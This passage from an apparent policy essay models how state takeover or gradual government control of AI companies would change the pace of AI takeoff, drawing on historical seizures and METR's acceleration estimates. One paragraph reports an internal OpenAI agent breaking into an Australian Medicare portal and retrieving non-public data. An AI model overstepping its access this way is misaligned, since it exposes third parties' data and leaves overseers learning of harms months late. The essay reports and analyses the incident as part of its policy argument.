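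The details of Amodei's proposals are mixed evidence for this explanation. A company that wanted weak rules to shield it from stronger ones would ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing instead that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law and that following the law should not protect companies from liability. On the other hand, a company worth a trillion dollars can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can.

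These explanations can all be true of the same company. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its safety practices push rivals to improve theirs. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence too, and encouraging others to do the same. So sincere worry about safety can lead a company to go faster even without a government threat.

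### Do the companies invite nationalization?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused AI companies of inviting nationalization by warning of danger while racing ahead. If a company says its product could kill everyone, the public may wonder why a private firm should own it. Porcaro, whose politics differ, similarly writes that the industry may have only itself to blame if the government one day believes its warnings.

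Ackerman's first column supports the charge. He opens by attacking Anthropic's own proposal for when regulators should block a model, which he describes as letting an AI kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. He uses the proposal to argue for taking the company away from its owners.

But other calls for public ownership don't depend on the warnings. Trump mostly talks about money. In *'It would make 'em rich'*, Hale (2026) reports that Trump wants Americans to profit from the companies' success. That argument would be just as strong if AI were perfectly safe. Thierer, who opposes government control, argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for political control. If so, AI companies would have faced such calls even if they had given no warnings.

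The companies mainly answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone else. Amodei adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first, and that the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. Lifland accepts that the US can't ignore China, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown.

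Sacks's argument also implies that if warnings bring on nationalization, companies have a reason to hide dangers from the public, as landowners do when they bury protected animals. The government would then learn less about the systems it might have to control.

### Why this record can't settle the question

Expected intervention and ordinary competition predict many of the same actions:

| What a company did | How expected intervention could explain it | Another explanation |
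|---|---|---|
| Anthropic committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing | It wants to finish before the government acts | Customers and rivals both demand more computing power |
| OpenAI discussed giving up 5 percent | A small stake might prevent a larger seizure | It wants goodwill and contracts |
| Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a call for pacing tools | A mild rule might prevent a takeover | All developers could gain from a slower race |
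| OpenAI shelved a model | A serious accident could trigger intervention | The model failed its tests |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | The same fear of an accident | Its security needed work |

We can't tell these explanations apart from the timing, because too much changed at once. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The midterm elections had just ended, and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. The models were also improving quickly, which gave companies more to gain from racing and officials more reason to intervene.

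Even a rise in the share of a company's chips used for research wouldn't necessarily mean the company had decided to hurry. When the Pentagon drives customers away from Anthropic, the company has more chips left over for research, and that alone could raise the share.

A better test would need a surprise that changed the risk of government takeover for some companies without affecting competition. If a court unexpectedly ruled that the government could seize controlling shares without paying for the rest of the company, the risk would rise for Anthropic and other developers whose founders hold special voting shares. It would rise much less for a developer with ordinary shares, while all of them would still face the same customers and supply of chips.

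If the companies were already publishing audited figures on chip use every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean propose, outsiders could compare the two groups. If the threat makes companies hurry, the exposed ones should pull ahead in research share soon after the ruling. In the extended version of Gan's model, a monthly takeover risk of 0.23 percent raises the share by 25 points, and half that increase would be about twice the 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean consider achievable. The comparison would work best in the first few weeks, before the less exposed companies noticed their rivals speeding up and sped up too.

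## How does the effect change with the stage at which the government acts?

Pooling can save nearly seven months if the merger takes effect on the first day of takeoff and interrupts nothing. A real state takeover might come much later, and it might stop research while the companies merged. The later it comes, the less of takeoff is left to speed up, so a takeover that could shorten takeoff if it came early could lengthen it if it came late.

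### A takeover at the start and a takeover in month 15

Gan doesn't model state takeovers, but we can use the equations to work out whether a takeover at a given stage would speed up or slow down takeoff. Suppose the government stops all research while it merges the leading companies, then resumes with four times the computing power of a single company. Chips keep accumulating during the halt and nothing else changes, so the project still uses half of its chips for research and has no lasting loss of productivity. Without the takeover, a single company would finish in month 18.

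Four times the chips doubles the speed of research. The merged project therefore breaks even if it resumes by the time a single company would have done half of the research that remained when the halt began. If the takeover comes in month m, the longest halt h that doesn't delay the end of takeoff is given by:

2^((m + h)/12) = ½ × (2^(m/12) + 2^1.5)

At the start of takeoff, the right side is 1.91 and the halt can last 11.2 months. In month 15, when a company at full speed is about halfway up the capability scale and has three months to go, the halt can last only 1.6 months.

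| Month of takeover | Capability reached | Longest halt without a delay | End of takeoff after a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 11.2 months | Month 14.6 |
| 3 | 4 percent | 9.1 months | Month 15.9 |
| 6 | 10 percent | 7.0 months | Month 17.2 |
| 9 | 18 percent | 5.1 months | Month 18.7 |
| 12 | 29 percent | 3.3 months | Month 20.4 |
| 15 | 49 percent | 1.6 months | Month 22.1 |

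A six-month halt thus makes takeoff end more than three months earlier if it begins on the first day, but four months later if it begins in month 15. The effect switches from acceleration to delay at a start date between months 7 and 8, when the models are still less than a sixth of the way up the scale.

A late takeover could save little time and, if the merger were badly managed, could lose far more. Even if the companies merged instantly in month 15, the project would finish only 1.4 months early. Less favorable assumptions reduce how long the halt could last without delaying the project overall. If no chips arrived during the halt, the limit would be 6.8 months for a takeover at the start and 1.4 months for one in month 15. If the merged project permanently lost a quarter of its research productivity, the limits would be 8.2 months and 1.1 months.

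A late halt also makes the rest of takeoff more abrupt. After six months without research, the project would complete the second half of the climb in about five weeks instead of three months. Safety researchers could use the halt to prepare, and in Gan's calibration, six months of their work reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 40 percent. The models that already exist would remain dangerous during the halt.

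A government that wants delay would get more of it by halting later. A 12-month halt followed by the same merger delays the end of takeoff by only two weeks if it begins at the start, but by almost ten months if it begins in month 15. Foreign competition could make the longer delay hard to accept. If a Chinese project were six months behind, as in the earlier example, a six-month American halt at the start would still leave the United States more than nine months ahead at the finish. The same halt in month 15 would cut the lead to less than two months.

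### How fast governments have moved

Governments can take legal control of an industry within days. President Woodrow Wilson announced a takeover of the American railroads on December 26, 1917, and it took effect two days later. The trains kept running because the railroads' own staff continued to operate them. President Harry Truman seized most of the steel industry overnight in April 1952, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. That was fast for a constitutional case, but still about a week longer than the halt a project could withstand in month 15.

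Orders under the Defense Production Act can also work quickly. On March 27, 2020, President Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The government announced a contract 12 days later, and the company, which had started preparing before the order, finished the 30,000 machines in about five months. A priority order for chips could be simpler, because the factories already make them, but it wouldn't merge any companies.

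Mergers take longer. Microsoft announced its purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and needed 21 months to complete it, largely because regulators objected. A government that wanted AI companies to merge could drop its own objections. The state itself ordered the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security. Most of the department's 22 agencies moved into it within about three months of the law, but federal auditors treated their integration as a serious risk for years.

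Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, may be the closest precedent. Google announced the merger in April 2023, continued research throughout, and released its first Gemini model less than eight months later. But the laboratories already had the same owner and used the same kind of chips, so rival companies would probably find a merger harder.

The Manhattan Project was slow to organize but moved quickly once someone was in charge. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a major expansion of the research in October 1941, and General Groves took command 11 months later. Within days of his appointment, the project received the top priority rating that Berg and Ho mention. Scientists began arriving at Los Alamos about six months later.

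If a government decided to act on the first day of takeoff and followed the same timetable, it would take over in month 11, when the longest harmless halt is 3.9 months. If research then stopped for the six months it took to open Los Alamos, takeoff would end in month 19.8. Most of the lost time would come before the takeover, while officials organized it and the companies worked through the period in which pooling helps most.

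When the government brought research on chain reactions together in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group kept experimenting in New York until it moved, rather than stopping for six months. A government AI project could likewise take control of the companies first and merge them while their work continued. If it took control on the first day of takeoff and the pooled chips became usable six months later, with no halt, it would finish in month 13. But if it took control in month 15 and the merger took three months, pooling would come too late to make any difference.

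### How soon a government would know

These timetables start when officials decide to act, but officials may not learn for some time that they need to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a recent Australian example of such a delay from documents released to parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

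OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, using an inbox for public tips, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

In total, the news took three months to reach the prime minister's office, about as long as the second half of the climb in capability takes at full speed. The company accounts for nearly all of the delay. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the breach and concedes that the company should have responded better. The US government has closer contact with the developers and might hear sooner, but it would also depend on them to notice what their agents had done.

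Besides watching for incidents, officials could watch the pace of research for warning signs. The best public evidence of that pace so far came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From internal data and interviews, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

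According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the published case for acceleration rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and this share is the most relevant to takeoff.

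Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed. Companies also make progress by training on more chips, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster researchers also run out of easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

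The public can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Cotra notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government deciding whether to intervene would badly want that analysis, because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

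Anthropic's earlier disclosures also looked more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speedup at less than a factor of two, while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. Even a small difference matters here because Anthropic's own safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same report, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

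METR's assessment took 85 days from the start of the work to publication. An assessment that began in month 15 and took as long would appear about a week before takeoff ended. One that began earlier could be very useful. In Gan's model, capability grows twice as fast in month 7 as on the first day of takeoff, and four times as fast in month 12. A government that acted as soon as the pace doubled could impose a halt of up to 6.4 months. If it found out 85 days late, the limit would be 4.6 months. Giving evaluators permanent access would avoid most of that loss, because they would already know the data and wouldn't have to start again each time.

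### How pace and intervention affect each other

A faster takeoff leaves a takeover less time to make up for any halt in research. If takeoff at full speed lasts 9 months instead of 18, a takeover on the first day can halt research for only 5.1 months before it causes a net delay. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the halt can last 26 months. For a takeover halfway up the capability scale, the limit is 0.9 months in the 9-month takeoff and 2.2 months in the 36-month one, so even in a very slow takeoff, a late takeover can halt research only briefly without causing a net delay.

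Fear of a takeover could make companies hurry before the government acts, which would shorten the time a merger could halt research. If they hurried as much as the model allows, a merger on the first day, with the same research share, could halt research for at most 8.8 months, compared with 11.2 months if they hadn't hurried.

However, warning signs may lead the government to intervene earlier. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could lead Washington to take much tighter control: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in areas such as cybersecurity or autonomous research, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A visible threshold could lead the government to act early in takeoff, or before it. If regulators discovered that they had missed a major training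 run, the government would tend to act late, when any halt is most likely to cause a net delay.

A government that takes over as soon as it sees research accelerating, hoping to keep it under control, might therefore do the opposite, because that is when pooling can speed up research the most. The takeover shortens takeoff unless the government also lowers the research share or halts research for more than 11 months. A government that acts later is more likely to delay takeoff by accident, but it also gives the companies longer to run the process without government involvement.

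The time left to prepare can also shrink suddenly. METR's estimate led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to predict earlier dates only three months after their previous update. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. This evidence of speed has already led them to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

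The evidence may also lead governments to speed up takeoff or let it continue. After a report that an American company has doubled its pace, China might pool its own resources, or the White House might conclude that the United States is winning and should continue. Early warning helps a government act sooner, whether its leaders choose to slow takeoff or speed it up.

### Gradual control without a halt

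Many people who expect soft nationalization think the government doesn't have to choose between an early and a late takeover, because it can add powers one at a time. The Cairo Review describes this gradual approach as much more likely than a sudden takeover. Researchers would keep their employers, offices and software, so work would never have to stop all at once.

Gradual pooling could speed up takeoff almost as much as an early merger. Suppose the government used its powers over chips to double the leading project's computing power in month 6 and again in month 12. If neither step interrupted research, takeoff would last 14.4 months. If each step stopped research for a month, it would last 15.7 months. A sudden takeover on the first day could match the 14.4 months only if it halted research for no more than about five and a half months.

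But most forms of soft nationalization, such as reporting duties and release powers, leave each company with its own chips and secrets. They avoid the halt a merger would cause, but they don't pool anything. In the Cairo Review's sequence, the state doesn't direct computing capacity or give priority access to chips until the third stage. If takeoff began during the first or second stage, there would be neither a gain from pooling nor a delay from a merger.

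China may be better able to intervene gradually. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing can already influence its companies through procurement, computing allocation and administrative guidance, so it has less need to seize them. It could move chips toward a favored developer while the others kept working. The article also warns that heavy-handed control could drive away a developer's best researchers, causing it to fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

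Gradual control works less smoothly when the government and a company disagree. During the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic objected that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised among companies, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled rule about who had the final say. A similar dispute over a model used for research could interrupt that research even without a takeover of the company.

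The government could also move from gradual control to a sudden takeover in a crisis. Takeoff could easily cause such a crisis in its last months, when the models are most capable and a merger has the least time to produce benefits.

Earlier preparation could still make a late takeover less disruptive. Officials who already had secure sites, compatible software and staff with security clearances would have less to arrange while research was stopped. If this preparation cut the halt from six months to one, takeoff would end in month 16.1 instead of month 20.4 after a takeover in month 12, and the takeover would speed up takeoff rather than slow it down.
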